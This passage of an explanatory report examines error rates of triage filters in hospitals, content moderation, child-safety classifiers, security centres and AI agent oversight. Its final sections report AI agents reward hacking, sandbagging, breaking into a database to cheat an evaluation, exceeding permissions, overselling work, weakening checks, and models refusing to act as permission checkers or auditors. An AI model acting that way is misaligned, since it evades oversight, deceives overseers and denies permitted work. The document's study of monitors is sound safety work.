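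At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct flags added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

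Those figures describe the original model. In 2022, Epic revised it, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later Michigan study of the original model, found that it did little better than chance when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. Some of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. Any successor must avoid this problem, because a filter that learns from its reviewers' actions can look accurate while flagging what they already know.

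### Attempts to cut alarms

Hospitals have several ways to reduce bedside alarms, and most of them do lower the number of alarms. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such attempts, five of which also checked whether patients were safe. Four of those five appear here.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit, 85% instead of 90% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients, compared with 2% |
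| Wider limits and delays, with oxygen monitoring for every patient | Only 4 per patient per day | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Several changes at once on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |
| Disposable heart-monitor wires (randomised trial) | 29% fewer alarms for signal failure | No adverse outcomes |

In the first trial, lowering the limit removed most of the alarms but left more patients short of oxygen for over a minute. A 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount, but it would have postponed the warning when oxygen fell suddenly. A new limit only moves the threshold, whereas disposable wires avoid this trade-off by improving the signal, as a better model would.

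The second row has the best results for patients, but fewer alarms may not be the reason, because the hospital had also extended monitoring to everyone on the ward. Wide limits probably made that practical by keeping alarms few. The children's ward combined several changes, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Missed emergencies are also rare enough that a small study could easily find none.

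Training can also produce results that look better than they are. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops for its nurses. False alarms fell by 54%, from 552 to 255. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 39% to 47%.

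But the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, while true alarms, including a few technical ones, rose from 142 to 267. The percentage improved because there were fewer alarms. The rise in true alarms suggests that the patients or the alarm limits differed between the two periods. The study reports no patient outcomes, so the fall in false alarms is its only clear gain.

### Deaths after ignored alarms

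Concern about alarm fatigue grew after a patient died at a well-known American hospital in 2010. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The monitor maker Philips describes a death after which the hospital complained that its monitor had failed to signal a cardiac arrest. The log recorded 11 alarms, and staff had acknowledged every one without walking over to the patient. Philips has an interest in finding that its equipment worked, but such a log is better evidence than anyone's memory. The case shows why the quick confirmations in the Swedish study don't prove that patients received quick attention.

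National totals are much less reliable than such investigations. Yousefinya and colleagues cite two counts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of harm involving medical devices. The FDA counted 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004, and 73 in four months of 2010, 33 of them involving bedside monitors. Taken at face value, the second count implies more than twice as many deaths a year as the first, but changes in reporting could explain the difference as easily as a real increase.

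The counts also cover several kinds of failure. In an "alarm-related" death, staff may have ignored the alarm, turned it down or never heard it, or the device may have failed to sound. Only some of these involve fatigue. Hospitals don't report every case. The patients in reported cases were often very ill already, so a faster response might not have saved them.

Misses are even harder to count. If a hospital widens its alarm limits and a patient deteriorates without crossing them, the log contains no ignored alarm. If the patient dies, investigators may attribute the death to the illness, so the count of alarm-related deaths can fall after a change that made patients less safe.

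## Content moderation records when thresholds change

Social media platforms use triage filters that can also act without a reviewer. A model scores each post on how likely it is to break the rules. The platform automatically removes the posts with the highest scores, sends those in the middle to a reviewer and leaves the rest up. No reviewer sees the false alarms among the automatic removals, so the platform learns of them mainly through appeals from the people who wrote the posts.

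### One score, two thresholds

Suppose that wrongly removing a post is 20 times as bad as spending the time to review one, that leaving up a harmful post is 50 times as bad, and that reviewers are always right. If a review counts as 1 unit of harm and a post has a probability *p* of breaking the rules, removing it without review has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − *p*), and leaving it up has an expected harm of 50 × *p*. Removing the post is therefore better than reviewing it when *p* is above 95%, and leaving it up is better than reviewing it when *p* is below 2%.

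When reviewers are scarce, each review displaces another, so its real cost rises. The table shows what happens to the two thresholds.

| Reviewer time | Leave up | Send to a reviewer | Remove automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (a review costs 1) | Below 2% | 2% to 95% | Above 95% |
| Scarce (a review costs 5) | Below 10% | 10% to 75% | Above 75% |
| No reviewers | Below 29% | None | Above 29% |

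A shortage of reviewers causes the platform to remove more harmless posts and leave up more harmful ones. With no reviewers, the two thresholds meet at 20/70, the value given by the basic cost rule.

Platforms also set different thresholds for different rules, since a terrorist video does more harm than a rude comment. They may change these thresholds as they learn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter safety policies and adjusts the policies once it better understands how people use the models.

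### Which posts reviewers see first

In November 2020, Facebook said it would order its review queue by how likely a post was to break the rules, how severe the harm would be and how fast the post was spreading. Its reviewers had previously worked through much of the queue in the order posts arrived. Google's Content Safety API, a tool other companies can use to find child abuse images, also assigns each image or video a review priority, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

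A simple version of Facebook's approach multiplies a post's chance of breaking the rules by its severity and the number of views still to come. Suppose an insulting post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules, a severity of 1 and 200 views to come, which gives it a score of 180. A post with dangerous medical advice has a 30% chance of breaking the rules, a severity of 5 and 10,000 views to come. Its score is 15,000, so it should come first even though it is probably allowed.

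Multiplying by views works badly when the harm falls on one person. If a man threatened his former wife in a group of five people, and the post had a 60% chance of breaking the rules, it would need a severity of 5,000 to rank above the medical advice. A platform that uses such a formula should have a separate queue for posts that suggest someone is in immediate danger.

### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and used automated systems to remove more videos without human review. It explained the choice that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. With fewer reviewers, it could remove too little or too much, and it chose to remove too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

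The table combines figures from that post and YouTube's transparency reports, with the percentages worked out from them.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Share of removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

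Removals almost doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The share of removals that people appealed stayed at just under 3%, so a greater willingness to appeal can't explain why reinstatements rose faster. The extra removals probably included a larger share of mistakes than the earlier ones.

The share of removals that were wrong is much harder to estimate. By YouTube's own judgement, at least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 49%, but that is surely too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Many others with a good case won't have appealed. YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos it removed without human review, so their owners had less to gain from an appeal.

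Comparing with the first quarter also makes the increase look unusually large. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the 2020 figure was only about 25% higher than a year earlier. The pandemic changed what people uploaded as well as who reviewed it. Still, YouTube considered the false alarms serious enough to bring back more human reviewers, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2020.

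Facebook also lost reviewers that spring. The number of posts it acted on for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to about 900,000 in the second. Facebook said it relied on human reviewers to judge these posts and had too few. People are unlikely to have posted half as much about self-harm during a lockdown, so Facebook probably missed many posts it would normally have removed. Appeal figures don't include these misses, because people appeal to get removed posts restored.

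### Meta in 2025

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require much higher confidence before removing a post. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, its policy chief Joel Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Meta's automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe harms such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, the company would usually wait for a user to report the post. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in a video that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

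In May, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. A more accurate filter could explain the drop, but so could fewer removals. Facebook acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter, down from 730 million in the previous one. If all removals had halved and the same share of them had been wrong, mistakes would have halved too.

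Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the better measure. In late 2025, Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. That means up to one in ten Facebook removals was still a mistake. Kaplan's estimate was 10% to 20%, so the improvement could be large or very small.

To estimate misses, Meta has people check a random sample of views for posts that broke the rules. It calls the share of views that contained such posts "prevalence". Between the same two quarters, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and that of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

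These increases are small in absolute terms, at about two or three more violent posts in every 10,000 views, but they add up to a lot of views on a platform with billions of users. An average can also hide a large increase for a few people, because someone being harassed sees far more abuse than the typical user.

Unlike appeals, prevalence covers posts that the filter left up, but it counts only what the current rules forbid. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct the same day it announced the new thresholds, so some posts that would have counted as misses in 2024 counted as acceptable in 2025. The rule change could also reduce mistaken removals without any improvement in the filter, since reviewers no longer had to apply some of the more contested rules.

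The changes Meta announced make a poor natural experiment because it changed its thresholds, its rules and its use of user reports at about the same time, and added reviewers to some decisions. Its figures support the conclusion that it made fewer mistaken removals and that some kinds of harmful content became slightly more common, but they can't show how much of either result came from the thresholds. Meta could have found out by first applying the new thresholds to a random sample of posts and measuring both kinds of error under the old rules.

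### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must do this twice a year and break the figures down by official EU language.

The Act doesn't give a formula for an error rate, and legitimate formulas can produce very different results. For the second quarter of 2020, YouTube could have reported 49% (the share of appeals that succeeded) or 1.4% (the share of removals that it reversed). Meta's figures for late 2025 imply that up to 10% of removals on Facebook were wrong, but Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people posted.

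A rate based on appeals also depends on the appeals process. If one platform puts an appeal button beside every removal and another hides it three menus deep, the second will reverse fewer decisions and appear more accurate. A platform can avoid this by having reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, as Meta does for its precision figure, but the platform is then checking its own decisions.

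Breaking the figures down by language is useful because a model trained mostly on English may do badly in Maltese or Estonian, but the breakdown leaves small samples. If reviewers recheck 100 removals in one language and find five mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

An error rate for removals measures only false alarms. A platform could keep that rate very low by removing only the most blatant posts. Anyone comparing two platforms would also need to know how much harmful content each left up, using the same definition of harmful.

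### What happens to reports of child abuse

Platforms in the United States must by law report what looks like child sexual abuse material that they find to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to police forces, which decide which ones to investigate. A platform's false alarms therefore take up the time of NCMEC's analysts and the police.

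The CyberTipline received 36 million reports in 2023. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people who send, process or investigate these reports. Police officers told them the volume was overwhelming, but the researchers concluded that the greater problem was telling which reports mattered most. Two reports can look the same even though one would lead to a child who is being abused now and the other would lead nowhere.

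Part of the reason is that many reports contain too little information, such as when they don't include anything useful about who uploaded a file. Others concern memes that people shared as a joke or in outrage. These memes may be illegal, so flagging them is correct by the platform's standards, but investigating the people who shared them rarely protects a child. Platforms can mark a file as a likely meme so that police can give it lower priority, but many don't.

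Automation also slows police down, and the platforms' own figures don't capture this delay. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had looked at them. Obtaining a warrant may take an officer far longer than the minute a platform saves by not having a person view the file.

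AI has since added to the volume of reports, partly because people use it to make abuse images. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The total for 2025 passed a million, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had gathered for training AI. The total therefore doesn't measure how many abuse images people made with AI. Amazon said it preferred to report too much rather than miss cases. NCMEC said police could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the material came from.

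Platforms also use AI to find suspected abuse. In February 2026, the *Guardian* reported complaints from American investigators that Meta's automated moderation was sending them large numbers of useless tips. One of them, a New Mexico special agent testifying in his state's case against Meta, described many of its tips as "junk". Neither he nor the other investigators gave a precision figure, but their complaint is consistent with what officers had told the Stanford researchers two years earlier.

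The number of reports a platform sends is, on its own, a poor basis for judging it. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, according to its child safety report for the first half of 2025. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) states that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of others send few or none. ROOST, which makes free safety software, expects reports to rise as more companies get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Investigators will then need better precision just to keep their false alarms from growing.

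### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Platforms find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of already verified images. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on uploads to the company's products. OpenAI's experts reviewed material only after a classifier had flagged it, so they would not normally see abuse images that the classifier missed.

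On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to organisations it approves. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped train and evaluate it. In a test on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier was therefore about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

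The last two figures describe the same result. If a queue 52% as long contains the same number of abuse images, precision must rise by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The number of false alarms the classifier removes depends on the old tool's precision, as this example with 1,000 flags from the old tool shows.

| Old tool's precision | Abuse images found by either tool | New classifier's flags | New precision | Fall in false alarms |
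|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 520 | 19% | 53% |
| 40% | 400 | 520 | 77% | 80% |

In both cases the gain is real, and raising the old tool's threshold would not normally have produced it. The 48% figure applies if OpenAI uses the whole improvement to reduce reviewing. OpenAI could instead use a lower threshold on the new classifier, review as many images as before and probably catch more abuse.

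With fewer flags, reviewers would see fewer harmless images but about the same number of abuse images. They may become better at recognising abuse if the low-prevalence effect applies to them, because abuse images would make up a larger share of what they see.

The result also doesn't show how much abuse both tools miss. The tools found the same number of images, but not necessarily the same ones. The new classifier could have caught 50 that the old tool missed and missed 50 that the old tool caught. Someone switching tools would want to know what kind of images those were.

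### Precision in testing and in use

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier that describes how it works, how well it performed and where it is weak. According to ROOST, the card includes a warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real uploads. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of images that show abuse. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the images show abuse, but less than 1% on a platform where one upload in 10,000 does.

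Each company that adopts the classifier therefore has to measure precision on its own uploads. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that the 48% reduction came from images uploaded to ChatGPT and may not apply elsewhere. A dating app or an image generator would have a different base rate and different harmless images that look suspicious.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result for each:

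- At fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The 72%, 25% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The fal figure is the classifier's precision on only the images it was most sure about, so its precision over all flags was probably lower. The invideo AI figure is the share of cases that ended in a particular punishment, which depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit measured sensitivity for one type of image and gave no false-alarm rate. None of the three measured how many abuse images the classifier missed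 among all uploads.

### Whose abuse the classifier misses

The model card also reports sensitivity by the estimated race of the child. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 of Black children and 97 to 155 in each of the other groups. An image of a Black child would be about two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected as an image of a child from another group.

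Lowering the threshold for everyone would find more images of Black children, but it would also add false alarms across all uploads. Using a lower threshold only for images of Black children would add fewer, but the system would first have to classify each child's race and would sometimes be wrong. Better training data could improve detection without either problem. OpenAI depends on other organisations for that data, so Rodriguez and colleagues describe the detection gap as a challenge for the whole field. They also caution that the real gap may differ from the measured one if the test images don't closely resemble those in circulation.

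ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. An average sensitivity would have hidden both the weakness on the youngest children and the racial gap. A safety team that knows about the age weakness can lower the score at which it sends doubtful images of very young children to a reviewer, if it has the capacity.

Other classifiers may be better or worse, but their makers have not published comparable figures. Some are trained without abuse images. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, these systems combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and they can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Changing the threshold won't fix this, because the systems detect nudity and estimate age rather than detecting abuse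 itself. A safety team choosing a product usually can't tell which method it uses.

Outsiders can't easily test the products, because possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing its weak results, as does ROOST. Neither is entirely detached, since ROOST worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its software, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works with ROOST. But their praise is understandable, because OpenAI's model card is the first for any classifier of this kind. ROOST has also begun researching how accurate such tools are, which could give safety teams figures that don't come from the companies whose products they are comparing.

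## Measured errors of filters for security alerts and AI agents

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software raises an alert when activity matches a known pattern or looks unusual, and harmless activity often triggers these alerts. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one real centre between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day. The centre protects a supercomputing site at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users. In slides about the study, Yang (2024) counts only 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022.

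One attack can set off many alerts, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.01% of the daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that base rate, a filter with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 1%.

### How AI screens security alerts

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 studies of AI that handles alerts after other software has raised them. They divide the work into four stages:

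- Filtering removes alerts that look harmless before an analyst sees them.
- Triage ranks the remaining alerts.
- Correlation groups alerts that may belong to one attack, such as a suspicious email, a strange login and a large upload.
- Language models then summarise the evidence and answer analysts' questions.

Filtering hides alerts, but triage can also cause misses if analysts never reach the bottom of the queue. According to the survey, filters in real use typically have to miss less than 2% of attacks, and developers try to remove as many harmless alerts as they can within that limit. AIDA, the language-model system described earlier, missed 3.1%, but that was only seven attacks, so it could have exceeded the limit by chance.

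Some of the best-documented results come from real security centres. In 2021, Ban and colleagues reported a filter that caught 99.6% of one organisation's most critical alerts with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. A filter with those rates for all alerts would have a precision of about 91% even at a base rate of 0.01%. Another system, DeepCASE, groups alerts that follow similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group as a whole. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. A 90% cut would still leave the supercomputing site with about 7,900 alerts a day, which would take 33 analysts a full working day at two minutes per alert.

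Only nine of the survey's 87 studies used real alerts or took place in a working centre, and four of those nine, including the 2021 study, share authors with the survey. The 2021 study also relied on data features that Ban and colleagues did not publish, so other researchers can't easily repeat it.

Most of the other studies used public test data. About two-thirds of the filtering studies used two collections of network traffic in which roughly one record in five is an attack. The filter with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 96% on such data, compared with 1% at the supercomputing site. Only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating the published results as upper bounds.

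The labels may be wrong too. Developers often train filters on analysts' past decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of a security operations centre judged alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason. If the labels in a test have a similar error rate, a measured miss rate of 1% or 2% may reflect mistakes in the labels as much as mistakes by the filter.

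Researchers also have to guess how bad a miss is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. At that ratio, if a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time, a missed attack costs $100. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million in 2024. Most missed alerts don't lead to a breach, but a ratio of 10:1 still seems far too low for most companies.

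### What "99% false positives" means

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of them in Britain. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for their own centre. One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

The interviews suggest that in most of these false positives, the software correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate. Analysts called these "benign triggers" and distinguished them from false alarms in a narrow sense, where nothing relevant to security had happened. For example, one centre's software looked for the words "drop table", a command that attackers use to delete data. A customer of the centre sold a piece of furniture with that name, and every sale set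 off the alarm.

As with hospital alarms, both kinds count as false alarms here but need different remedies. Raising the threshold does little about benign triggers, because they match exactly what the filter looks for. The filter needs more information about the organisation. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a security tool their colleagues had installed without telling them. Another grew suspicious when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday, then learned that Friday was the customer's day off.

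Learning to ignore benign triggers is also risky. For example, some companies have decided to tolerate outdated versions of Java, which produce many alerts. These versions are still a real weakness, so a filter that hides all alerts about them could hide an important one.

Alahmadi and colleagues relied on analysts' impressions and did not count alarms, so the share that are benign triggers remains unknown. They recruited participants through their contacts with senior managers, and only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. But the complaint has persisted as the software has changed. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a software vendor's survey of 168 security leaders. Asked what wasted most of their teams' time, 26% said chasing false positives and low-priority alerts, the most common answer.

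### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents that its own staff use. In March 2026, it released figures for the monitor's first five months, which were reported by the trade publication IT Brief UK. The monitor had checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour as a test. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately works towards a hidden goal.

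This is a light workload, about seven alerts a day. If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor sent one in 20,000 to a person, so the false-alarm rate at this level would have been 0.005% even if every alert had been false.

The figures show much less about how well the monitor works. Its precision depends on how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests and how many of the rest were confirmed by reviewers. Its sensitivity depends on how much bad behaviour occurred in the millions of sessions that nobody read. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed it.

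OpenAI's main evidence on misses is that the monitor flagged every incident employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees probably notice the most obvious incidents. The number of reports also matters, because a monitor with a true sensitivity of 70% could plausibly have caught them all if there were only ten.

The absence of severe alerts up to March is a poor guide to how more capable agents behave. Zhang (2026) notes in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* that by August 2026, an internal OpenAI agent had broken into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

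### The two stages of auto mode

Anthropic measured misses and false alarms for auto mode, the filter that checks Claude Code's actions before they run. Many actions never reach the filter's model because Claude Code automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The model checks everything else, including commands and web requests. It gets only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The model did worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

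The quick first stage described earlier leans towards blocking, and the second stage reasons through whatever the first blocks and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real dangerous actions and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
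|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can undo a block but never add one, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. Based on these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions it saw and about 11% of the real dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage raises the precision of a block from about 1% to about 17%.

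The second stage also makes long sessions practical. After 20 blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. False alarms would bring an agent to that limit after an average of about 235 harmless actions with only the first stage, and about 5,000 with both.

The rise in real misses, from 6.6% to 17%, amounts to only five or six of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

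Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In its later study, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which suggests that few people check that carefully.

### When users don't state their limits

AmPermBench, a benchmark from Ji and colleagues, tests how filters judge what a user has agreed to. In each of its 128 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The requests are deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old experiment files without mentioning that it may delete only her own. Each task has a list of what the agent may change, and any action that changes something else counts as forbidden.

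In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran these tasks on Claude Code and two similar agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added to each request a sentence stating the limits and reran the filters on the same actions.

| Filter | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Missed with limits stated | Blocked with limits stated |
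|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20% to 26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, Claude Code's filter blocked 46% of forbidden actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two filters blocked a smaller share of forbidden actions than of permitted ones.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude Code's agent attempted only 24 forbidden actions. Its filter missed 13 of them during the tasks. When Yang and colleagues repeated the check twice on the same actions, it missed 10 and 16.

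The filters did badly mainly because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Stating the limits reduced both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

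Switching to a stronger model did not make up for unclear limits. The Codex and Qwen Code filters missed slightly more forbidden actions after the switch. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to do the second-stage check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134, so the drop in misses is misleading on its own.

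These results are compatible with Anthropic's miss rate of 17% because the tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic used 52 actions, taken from ordinary work, that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, whereas AmPermBench consists of requests that leave out something important. The error rate for a particular user depends on how often she doesn't state her limits. False alarm rates also vary widely. Claude Code's filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test, 37% of permitted ones in AmPermBench and about 12% in a set of banking and messaging tasks, although the last two tests used a newer version.

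### AI auditors that read whole transcripts

An auditor reads the record of an agent's work after the agent has finished, which can be a huge task. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that these models were often unreliable and that one tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

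Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on MALT, a collection of transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled bad behaviour. They looked at two kinds:

- Reward hacking is when an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It instead edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass.
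- Sandbagging is when an agent deliberately does worse than it could, to hide what it is capable of.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its recorded reasoning, so an agent that sandbagged on its own might leave different traces. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to act as auditors, so a more capable model could be less useful for this work.

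False-alarm rates can differ widely between auditor models that use the same threshold. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six inexpensive models estimate the probability of reward hacking in about 5,000 examples from six datasets, and flagged every example scored above 50%. The false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. A team that changes its auditor but keeps the same threshold could therefore get 16 times as many false alarms.

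Auditors also did worse on material that resembles real agents' work. On MALT and a similar collection of long transcripts, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their sensitivity was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in several ways, so length may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which long agent sessions often produce.

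### What the error rates mean for real sessions

To estimate an auditor's precision in real use, a team needs to know how often agents misbehave there. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge whether agents in 8,600 real coding sessions oversold their work, such as by declaring it complete when it was unfinished, or weakened the checks on it without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

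Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe weakening of checks appeared in 1.9% and 0.0%, respectively. The base rate can therefore differ about twentyfold between two groups of users. These figures come from a filter, so they include some errors, although Zhang designed it to avoid false alarms in the severe category.

The table applies the sandbagging test's 80% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate to a million sessions. The first two rows use base rates close to Zhang's, and the last is for a much rarer behaviour.

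| Base rate | Cases | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
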